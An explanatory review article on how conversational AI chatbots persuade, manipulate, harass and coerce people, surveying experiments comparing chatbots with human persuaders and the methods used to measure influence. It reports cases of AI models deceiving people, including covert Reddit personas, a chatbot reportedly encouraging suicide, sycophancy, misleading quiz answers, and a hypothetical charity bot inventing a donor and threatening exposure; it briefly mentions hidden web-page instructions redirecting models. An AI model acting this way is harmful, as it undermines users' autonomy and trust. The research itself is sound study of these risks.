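# Persuasion, personal targeting and harassment by conversational AI chatbots

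## What these chatbots are and what they can do to a person

A conversational AI chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to converse with people in text, speech or video. The best-known example is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Others answer shop customers' questions, coach people who want to lose weight, or act as a friend. All of them can affect what users believe and do, and not always to the users' benefit. Researchers, companies and regulators are studying how strong this influence is and when it becomes something worse than argument.

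Advertisements and leaflets also influence people, but El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, gave three reasons for treating conversation with a machine as a new kind of risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply. Over a long acquaintance, it can influence a person through shifts too small to notice. People review so few of these conversations that they miss most of the ones that go wrong.

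### How a company turns a language model into a chatbot

A large language model begins as a system for continuing text. Its developer has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of writing, and adjusts its internal numbers after each error. After this general training, the model can continue a recipe, a sermon or a blackmail letter, but it does not yet take part in a conversation.

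The model learns that role in post-training, when the company trains it further on conversations in which it supplies only one party's lines. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), calls that party the assistant. Companies also have people rate competing replies, and train the model towards the ones those people prefer. This makes the answers more agreeable, but research that El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed links such training to false confidence and sycophancy (a drift towards whatever the user already thinks), even when nobody asks for either.

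Many chatbots reach the public through an operator, such as a shop, charity, campaign or start-up, that rents the model and builds a product around it. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".) The operator writes instructions that the product puts into the model's input before anything the user types, and users typically do not see them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that users may not know these messages exist and may have different goals from the operator, but it still ranks the operator above the user. Fixed rules that only OpenAI can write come first, followed by rules OpenAI can vary between products, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context alone can override.

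OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two editions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the ranking by arguing that training a model to choose which instructions to obey would leave the company deciding moral questions for everyone. The company also commits not to let its models be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. In 2025 it conceded that its released models did not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it on private machines is not bound by the ranking at all.

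A chatbot's memory depends mostly on what the application includes in the input. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing once a conversation ends. The application sends the earlier exchange again with each new message, and a product with a memory feature adds notes from past conversations. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the application drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. The 2026 Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's interpretation of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using this information silently or naturally where possible, without revealing anything private. This makes the help smoother, but it also means that a remark someone made in March can shape an answer in June with no visible sign.

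A voice chatbot either turns the user's speech into text, runs the model, and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice, or feeds the audio directly to the model, which preserves tone as well as words. With video, the chatbot also has a face. El-Sayed and colleagues list intonation, facial expression and gaze among the features that lead people to attribute human traits to a machine, but note that a chatbot with a face can still offer plain factual argument.

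### Where the influence starts

An operator can instruct a chatbot to persuade people. Often this is ordinary commerce, as when a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's goods. Researchers in Zurich went much further when they secretly had OpenAI's GPT-4o write replies on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) recounts that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The people on the forum had agreed to argue with one another, but not with an AI posing as a person.

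A user can also ask a chatbot for messages to send to someone else, such as ones meant to win over a voter or wear down a former partner. El-Sayed and colleagues define AI persuasion to include text that a person can use word for word, but not general advice on how to be persuasive. The recipient has no account with the company and may not know that a machine wrote the messages.

A model can also persuade people without being asked to. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this scarier than the better-known dangers. He said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that if the whole world talks to one model, it "just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Neither man offered data, but there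 are reports of individual cases. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a press report of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's current Spec groups the risks slightly differently, into harmful instructions from users and operators, failures that originate with the model, and manipulation by third parties. These third parties are outsiders who mislead the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. A chatbot can therefore work against its user on behalf of someone unknown to both the user and the operator.

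Where an assessor needs to look depends on who, if anyone, ordered the influence. An operator's orders are in the hidden instructions, and a user's are in their requests. Influence that nobody ordered appears only in ordinary conversations, so it is the hardest to find.

### Five ways to get a donation

Suppose a charity has set up a chatbot to collect donations, and it is talking to a woman whose mother died in the spring.

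The chatbot begins by explaining what the money buys, answering her doubts and pointing her to the audited accounts, which she can check. She is free to say no, so this is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication they can reject. El-Sayed and colleagues would call it rational persuasion, because it supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

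Next it tells her that a wealthy donor, who does not exist, will double any gift that arrives before midnight. This is manipulation, which means influencing a person by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons they could inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief.

A chatbot can also manipulate someone without making a false claim. For example, it could bring up the donation on her mother's birthday and dwell on how few chances people get to make their parents proud. Nothing about the charity has changed, but her state of mind has, and the chatbot has timed its message to exploit that. But El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound reasoning takes feelings into account. If the charity runs the hospice that nursed her mother, her gratitude is a good reason to give.

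Their paper formally defines manipulative output as output that is likely to change or reinforce what someone does, believes or prefers; works by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to damage the person's capacity to decide for themselves. This definition does not require intention, although a definition of manipulation between people that they quote does. Leaving intention out is useful because nobody has to settle whether software can intend anything, and influence that no one ordered can still count as manipulation.

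Suppose the chatbot sends fifty messages, all true and polite, after she has asked it to stop. This is harassment, meaning repeated unwanted conduct that is aimed at a particular person and causes alarm or distress. El-Sayed and colleagues have no category for it because they sort influence by how it works on a decision, and harassment need not aim to influence a decision. No single message would reveal the harassment, so an assessor has to see all of the messages and her request to stop.

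Last, the chatbot says it will tell her employer about the debts she mentioned unless she pays. A threat is a statement that harm will come to someone, with or without a demand. Laws differ on when a threat is a crime. Tying the threat to a demand makes it coercion, which forces a person to act against their will by making the consequences of refusing too severe. If the chatbot had written only that her employer would soon hear about the debts, that would have been a threat but not coercion.

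El-Sayed and colleagues are less clear on this point. In 2024 they described the coercive capabilities of AI as largely hypothetical and left physical coercion aside, but they also listed threats among manipulative strategies, with the example of a system that ends the conversation unless the user complies. The two treatments are consistent if the size of the threatened harm separates coercion from manipulation. Most people can ignore a chatbot that threatens to end the conversation. A threat to expose them to their employer is harder to ignore, and carrying it out takes only text and an email address.

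Writers also disagree about what counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the term to offering reasons that people can inspect and reject. Linch defines it more broadly, to include deception, capturing attention and building relationships. El-Sayed and colleagues count both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion but exclude coercion. Their usage suits the experimental evidence best, because a questionnaire that records a changed opinion does not by itself show whether an honest argument or a trick changed it.

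They also distinguish process harm, which lies in how the influence works, from outcome harm, which lies in what follows from it. If the invented donor moves the woman to support an excellent charity, she has suffered process harm even though the money does good. If honest reasons move her to give away the rent, she has suffered only outcome harm. A company that screens only for bad outcomes will miss the first case.

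### True facts that mislead

A variant of the first conversation is harder to classify. The chatbot tells the woman that donations dug forty wells last year, but leaves out that thirty of them have since run dry. Everything it says is true, and it gives her a relevant fact, as rational persuasion requires. Manipulation, on the definition above, requires misrepresentation or an exploited bias, and the charity and its critics would disagree about whether the omission misrepresents anything.

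El-Sayed and colleagues group cherry-picking with defaults and framing, as a way of arranging the choice in front of a person. They rate that group as an intermediate risk, below deception. They reason that any speaker has to select and arrange information, and that selection becomes manipulative when it uses people's biases to conceal or distract from what is most relevant. Applying this test requires someone to judge what was most relevant. Advocates also select information, and no one expects a barrister to argue the other side's case, but a court has an opponent who can point out what was left out, and a private chat usually doesn't.

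The paper acknowledges that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In its example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. I don't think this makes the distinction useless, and the paper doesn't conclude that either, because the audited accounts and the imaginary donor still fall on opposite sides of it.

Checking claims one at a time therefore cannot show that a conversation was acceptable. An assessor also has to ask what the person would have wanted to know before giving.

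### From Project Debater to Altman's forecast

Machines that argue are older than today's chatbots. IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, matched a transcript of the opponent's speech against a list of arguments it had prepared for, and assembled its own speeches from templates. In February 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Audience support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 per cent and opposition rose from 13 to 30, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), so Natarajan won. The opening vote favoured him because it left him far more of the audience to win over. In a more reliable comparison, raters read opening speeches on 78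 motions without knowing their origin, and scored Project Debater above every other automatic system and below human experts. Slonim and colleagues wrote that debate lies in a territory "where humans still prevail".

In October 2023 Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He made the prediction in a one-sentence post and did not say what would count as superhuman. By 2026 chatbots were beating expert debaters in short controlled conversations, though Linch doubts that they do as well in the real world.

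### What an assessor has to settle

The questions below are ordered so that later ones build on earlier ones. For example, a claim that personal data doubles a chatbot's effect means little until the reader knows what the effect is and how it was measured.

1. What changed, a belief or an action, by how much, and compared with what control group?
2. Which people did the chatbot do better or worse than? Passers-by and professional fundraisers set very different standards.
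3. What made it persuasive: the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions, or the sheer quantity of facts it produced?
4. Does it persuade better when it has personal data about the person?
5. Can it find a weak point, such as grief or debt, without being given one?
6. What do a voice and a face add to the same words?
7. Do findings in one language hold in another?
8. Will it harass or threaten someone on request, or with no request at all?
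9. How much of the effect survives in ordinary life, where people are busy and can close the window?
10. Which safeguards reduce the harm, and who has checked that they do?

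## Measuring how far a conversation changes a mind or an action

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's influence with a randomised experiment, in which some people talk to a chatbot that tries to persuade them and others talk to one that doesn't. The results depend a lot on what the researchers measure afterwards, because the approach that changes opinions most can be the worst at collecting signatures.

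### The standard experiment

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version with people from Prolific, a website that pays users to take part in research.

1. The participant reads a statement about UK policy and answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is the first rating.
2. A computer assigns the participant at random to a persuasive conversation or to the control group.
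3. The participant exchanges text messages for two to ten turns, typically six turns over 14 minutes. People in the control group also chat with an AI, but about a neutral subject, which makes this an active control.
4. The participant answers the same three questions again.
5. The researchers compare the second ratings of the two groups.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including things nobody thought to ask about. Any difference at the end that is too large for chance must then come from the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, define the persuasive effect as that difference:

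persuasive effect = average second rating (persuaded group) − average second rating (control group)

Here is an invented example with eight people and the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre".

| Person | Group | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuaded | 20 | 20 |
| B | Persuaded | 40 | 60 |
| C | Persuaded | 55 | 66 |
| D | Persuaded | 65 | 74 |
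| E | Control | 25 | 27 |
| F | Control | 35 | 37 |
| G | Control | 55 | 55 |
| H | Control | 65 | 69 |

Both groups start at an average of 45. The persuaded group ends at 55 and the control group at 47, so the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points (pp). Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the full 10-point change, including the 2 points that appeared without any persuasion.

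In real experiments the groups rarely start exactly level, so researchers adjust for the first rating:

adjusted effect = difference in second ratings − b × difference in first ratings

Here b is how many points higher the second rating typically is for each extra point on the first. If the persuaded group had started 2 points ahead and b were 0.9, 1.8 points of its final lead would come from that head start. The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in second ratings comes from what people thought beforehand.

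Asking the same question twice could distort the answers, for instance if people repeat their first number to look consistent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) varied the design of six classic political experiments with 13,163 people and concluded that asking twice is better for most purposes.

### What an average shift hides

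In the contest with expert humans, chatbots moved opinion by about 13 percentage points on average. The share of people who changed sides could be higher or lower than 13%, depending on where people started and how the movement was spread among them. Everyone might have moved 13 points, or about a quarter might have moved 50 points while the rest didn't move. If everyone had gone from 20 to 33, nobody would have crossed the midpoint, but a move from 45 to 58 would have taken everyone across it. In the invented example, the effect was 8 percentage points, but one person in four crossed the midpoint.

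Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people switched sides. Of the people who opposed a statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. An assessor needs this kind of count alongside the average to estimate how many people a chatbot could win over.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after every message from the chatbot. A statistical procedure sorted 84 of them into two groups. In one group, 44 people moved by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The sample is small and the procedure would have produced groups from almost any data, but the spread is wide enough to make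 the combined average, about 0.23, a poor guide to how far a particular person will move.

Asking people whether they changed their minds gives another figure. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), Americans discussed policy with chatbots that were not instructed to persuade them. On US political questions, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, and ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts movement in either direction, so it isn't a persuasive effect. If one person moves up a point and another moves down one, the average movement is one point but the net shift is zero.

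Other studies report changes in opinion in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a single open argument with a chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Converting this to points requires knowing the standard deviation. If it is 25 points, for example, the change is 9 points.

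### From opinions to signatures

Changing a rating commits a participant to nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (April 2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots can also get people to act. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments. Each participant rated a real petition, on a subject such as facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, and the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to get the person to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

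Participants who wanted to sign went to a separate web page, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step, and the signatures went to the real petition.

The chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Here a percentage point means one person in a hundred, because each person either signs or doesn't. The larger effect in the second experiment does not show that newer models persuade better, because the researchers also changed the instructions and some of the petitions.

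They then checked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. For each of 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, they calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose together perfectly. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but both estimates are imprecise. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.18 from eight points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

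The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Concentrating on facts and expert findings about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures (16.2 pp). A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, reached 23.7 pp, and helping people plan when and how they would act reached 21.2 pp. Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Attitudes moved most in the conditions where participants felt they had learned most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but perceived learning had no detectable link with signing. All eight strategies worked, though, so an assessor who finds that a chatbot avoids one of them has learned little about whether it can get people to act.

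Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already wants trees protected has little room to change their opinion, but may never have signed anything. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a test of opinions alone would miss a chatbot that is good at turning sympathisers into donors or activists.

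Even so, signing a petition takes little effort. In the first experiment, participants also gave an average of 8p more from their study bonus after the persuasive conversation. They could raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, but the chatbot added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer reliable when the child-poverty petition was excluded. These scales are not directly comparable, but the weakest result came from the task that took the most effort. In a separate contest with professional canvassers, the most anyone could give was a £1 bonus. These results don't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone to give away their rent money or refuse a vaccine.

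### Errors that look like persuasion

If a study's control group answers the questions but talks to nobody, any difference between the groups could come from the experience of chatting with an AI rather than from the argument. This was a particular risk for Hewitt and colleagues because half their topics concerned chatbots, and a pleasant conversation about anything might make people think better of chatbots. Their control group therefore talked to an AI about travel. An active control like this removes the effect of chatting, but it does not show what people would have concluded by thinking about the issue on their own for ten minutes.

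Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which economists call experimenter demand. An active control does not solve this problem, because only the treatment group has just talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular answer.

A good deal of evidence suggests that experimenter demand effects are usually weak. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told some of their more than 12,000 participants the purpose of the study, and the results did not change. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) gave participants deliberate hints in 11 standard tasks and estimated limits on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed participants hard in opposite directions and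 could not eliminate or reverse an effect, including among Prolific users. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays the political scientist Gaurav Sood's less comforting explanation that survey participants may not respond to hints because they barely read them. People who spend 14 minutes in a conversation are probably paying more attention, so the reassuring results may not fully apply to them.

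The size of an effect helps show how much of it could come from participants trying to please the researchers. In the second petition experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, close to the 0.13 that hints about the researchers' aims might produce on their own. A wish to please is a less plausible explanation for the signatures, because participants had to give an email address to sign. In the contest with expert humans, part of the AI's effect on opinions remained months later, when participants had less reason to give the answer the chatbot had argued for.

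Dropout can make a chatbot look more persuasive than it was if people who dislike its pushiness close the window and only the rest are measured. Suppose 5% of the people assigned to the chatbot leave, and the rest move 13 points on average. If those who left did not move at all, the true average is 12.35. If annoyance moved them 20 points the other way, it is 11.35. Dropout on this scale cannot account for a large effect, but it could cancel an effect of 1 point.

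In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of people left after assignment, with no sign that the rate differed between models or strategies. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants, and the losses were somewhat uneven. Their main findings held when they replaced each missing second rating with the person's first one, which assumes that those who left had not changed their minds.

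Dropout was also uneven in two of the studies that compared AI with human experts, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a stricter check called Lee bounds. This check trims the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share. It does this once by removing the highest ratings and once by removing the lowest, which gives a best and a worst case, and the AI stayed ahead in both.

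### AI judges and simulated people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and some, such as testing how well a chatbot can swindle someone, would be unethical. Many developers and researchers therefore have the chatbot try to persuade another AI, or ask an AI to judge whether an argument would persuade people. The evidence that these substitutes behave like people is poor.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on old posts from r/ChangeMyView, where people mark the replies that changed their view. The models separately judged each reply in 3,016 pairs, each made up of one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 to 0.18. The models gave too little weight to emotional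 appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026), by contrast, reports that its AI judge tracks the same kind of label well. The results may differ because the models were shown different material. Chen and colleagues showed their models only the post and one reply. The Ψ-Bench team applied its judge to human dialogues, but did not score persuasive effect on counselling data because those records lack the patient's reaction. The judge therefore probably saw people's reactions in the dialogues it did score for persuasive effect, and recognising that someone has been persuaded is easier than predicting it.

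Replacing the person with a program can reverse a result. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model and human persuaders tried to talk a target into choosing one of three policies. The first target was a strictly rational program that responded only to relevant facts about the policies. When the persuaders had to discover what the program knew and valued, o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the target's views from the start. A developer who tested only against the program could have concluded that o3 was a weak persuader.

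Moore, Goodman and colleagues found that ordinary language models playing the target also err by conceding too much to a naive persuader. The team built a simulated target that tracks several linked beliefs and updates them after each message. An AI judge gave it 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulations. However, these scores depend on the kind of judgement that Chen and colleagues found unreliable.

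Automated tests also produce conflicting results. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine of them on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and among the five most advanced models it was zero. One AI judge's verdicts matched human verdicts 77% of the time, but the judge was comparing written explanations, not predicting whether anyone would change their mind.

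Part of the disagreement comes from refusals, which the researchers scored as zero persuasion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game that required tricking a simulated person into saying a codeword. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to argue for false claims, it corrected them in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the simulated person 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model that scores low on a manipulation test could therefore still manipulate very well if someone got past its refusals, so an assessor needs separate figures for how often a model tries to manipulate and how often it succeeds when it tries.

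## Choosing the people a chatbot is compared with

A control group shows whether a chatbot persuades at all. To claim that it persuades better than people do, researchers also need people attempting the same task. Those people could be strangers typing for a small fee, political consultants or a mother talking to her son. Published results range from a tie to a threefold advantage for AI, depending on who the humans were, which model they were compared with and how the humans and the AI communicated.

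The most useful comparison is usually with whoever would otherwise do the job. A charity considering replacing its fundraisers with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with fundraisers. A bank worried about fraud needs a comparison with practised fraudsters, but none of the experiments below included any.

### An average of zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, drawn from seven publications with 17,422 participants. They found no overall difference in persuasiveness (g = 0.02, 95% CI −0.048 to 0.093).

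Hedges' g expresses results from different scales in a common unit, the standard deviation:

g = J × (average for AI − average for humans) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J = 1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)

N is the number of participants. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences, but with 300 people it is 0.997 and barely changes the result. A positive g favours the AI. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 is a lead of half a point for the AI, and the interval runs from about 1 point in the humans' favour to about 2 points in the AI's.

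The average difference between AI and humans was near zero, but AI did better than humans in some comparisons and worse in others. About 76% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance would explain (a statistic called I²).

Hölbling and colleagues checked whether the model, the format or the topic explained the differences. None did so reliably when tested alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Compared with humans, AI did better in conversations than in single written messages (by 0.49), better on health than on politics (by 0.22), and better with GPT-4 than with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 (by 0.24).

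These figures are not very reliable. The calculation fits six numbers to 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its much stronger successor, GPT-4. For conversations about health, it predicts a large lead of 0.44 for GPT-4, although none of the seven publications tested a chatbot in such a conversation.

The analysis also leaves out the humans' skill and pay. The human side ranged from a public health authority's vaccination messages to strangers in an online quiz, and the average doesn't distinguish between them. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models are old. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message with no conversation. The zero result fairly summarizes that early research, but it gives little indication of how a current chatbot would do against a skilled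 person.

### Paying both sides

Human persuaders are easier for a chatbot to beat when they have no incentive to succeed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid persuaders for succeeding and their targets for answering correctly. They recruited 888 people to take a quiz and 354 to persuade them. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, some on general knowledge and some on the near future, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader and others with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a control group answered alone.

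Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a paid human. Both figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so it is more informative to compare accuracy with that of the control group, who answered alone and got 70.2% right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human, so Claude lowered it by about twice as much.

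When the researchers removed questions that almost everyone got right or wrong without help, Claude still had a statistically reliable advantage at misleading people, but no longer had one at steering them to correct answers.

The lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 percentage points ahead of the humans and lost about one point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Their trust in human persuaders did not fall in this way. A comparison based on a single exchange would therefore have overstated Claude's lead over human persuaders once quiz takers had a chance to notice it was wrong.

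In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over humans (62.6% against 59.3%). It did better than humans at misleading people, but Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the humans from the earlier experiment because the follow-up had no human persuaders.

These people were paid, but they were not experts. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. One person who had to argue that Darwin's ship was not the Beagle wrote that he had sailed on the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude, given the same task, said that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. The experiment shows that a 2024 model could outperform motivated amateurs at a quiz in which people had few strong views to defend. Professional persuaders might do better than those amateurs.

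### Experienced debaters and political consultants

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used stronger opponents. They entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. In this format, two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged it without knowing who had written what.

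The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The percentage probably counts raters' verdicts, since 100 debates cannot produce 51.2 wins. With 500 verdicts, chance could move the percentage by more than 4 points in either direction, so the result was effectively a tie. The ranking is also approximate, because each human averaged only about five debates. Raters scored the model higher for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher for convincingness, evidence or originality.

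Winning a debate is a different task from changing an opponent's mind. The raters heard both sides of the case, while a person in a private chat usually hears only one.

Political consultants are closer to the people a campaign might replace with a chatbot. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight consultants to write messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, election rigging and deportation, and gave GPT-4 the same request. They tested the messages on 4,955 Americans in late 2023. GPT-4's messages moved opinion 3.0 points further than the consultants' did when written for a statement, and 2.4 points further when written against one.

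All of this lead came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, but did no better than them when arguing for mandates. All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, so they showed no obvious sign of making less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. Eight Republicans might have produced the opposite pattern. Consultants may also normally spend weeks on a message and work in teams, and they don't usually write short arguments. A professional title is therefore weak evidence of skill at an experiment's particular task.

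### Nearly 19,000 conversations

When Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with expert humans, they went to unusual lengths to find good human persuaders and give them a fair chance. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations, 6,923 persuadees and 295 human persuaders. Three experiments measured opinions on UK policy, and the other measured donations.

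Human persuaders were logged in and waiting alongside the AI, and nobody told the people being persuaded whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI was one of several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Recruitment and preparation | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | Prolific users, with no selection for skill | 8.2 |
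| Tournament winners | Prolific users who came through four rounds of a persuasion contest, which also served as practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World-championship debaters, with about 90 minutes of practice on real persuadees | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

Half of the canvassers had held about 10,000 conversations or more in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. Experts could also win £1,000 bonuses, so lack of motivation does not convincingly explain why they lost.

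AI's lead varied by up to 3.6 points depending on which humans it was compared with. A study with only random lay people would have reported a lead of 8.2 points, nearly twice the lead over elite debaters. The order of the three skilled groups is less certain, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' result, 4.3 to 7.5, includes the estimates for the other two.

The tournament winners may be the most revealing group because they earned their places by persuading strangers by text, whereas debaters train to impress judges and canvassers work mainly by speaking. Choosing the winners over random lay people reduced AI's lead by only about a third.

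Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the averages hid a few exceptional humans, and found no individual who outperformed the AI. They estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by less than a point, so a human as good as the AI would have been far outside the normal range. However, elite debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person's ability precisely. The result suggests that exceptional persuaders are rare in the groups tested, but does not rule them out elsewhere.

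In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information, so trying to compete with a machine on facts does not explain why people lost. Tiredness does not explain it either, because the persuaders' results did not decline over a run of conversations.

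### Coaching, and two figures for the same debaters

The elite debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were, which makes it hard to improve. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave debaters a coaching tool for a further experiment that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

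The size of the improvement depends on which earlier figure this one is compared with, because the paper gives AI's lead over uncoached debaters as both 4.6 and 6.0 points. The researchers got 4.6 by pooling the AI conversations from all three opinion experiments, and 6.0 by using only those from the debaters' own experiment, where the AI presumably did slightly better than usual.

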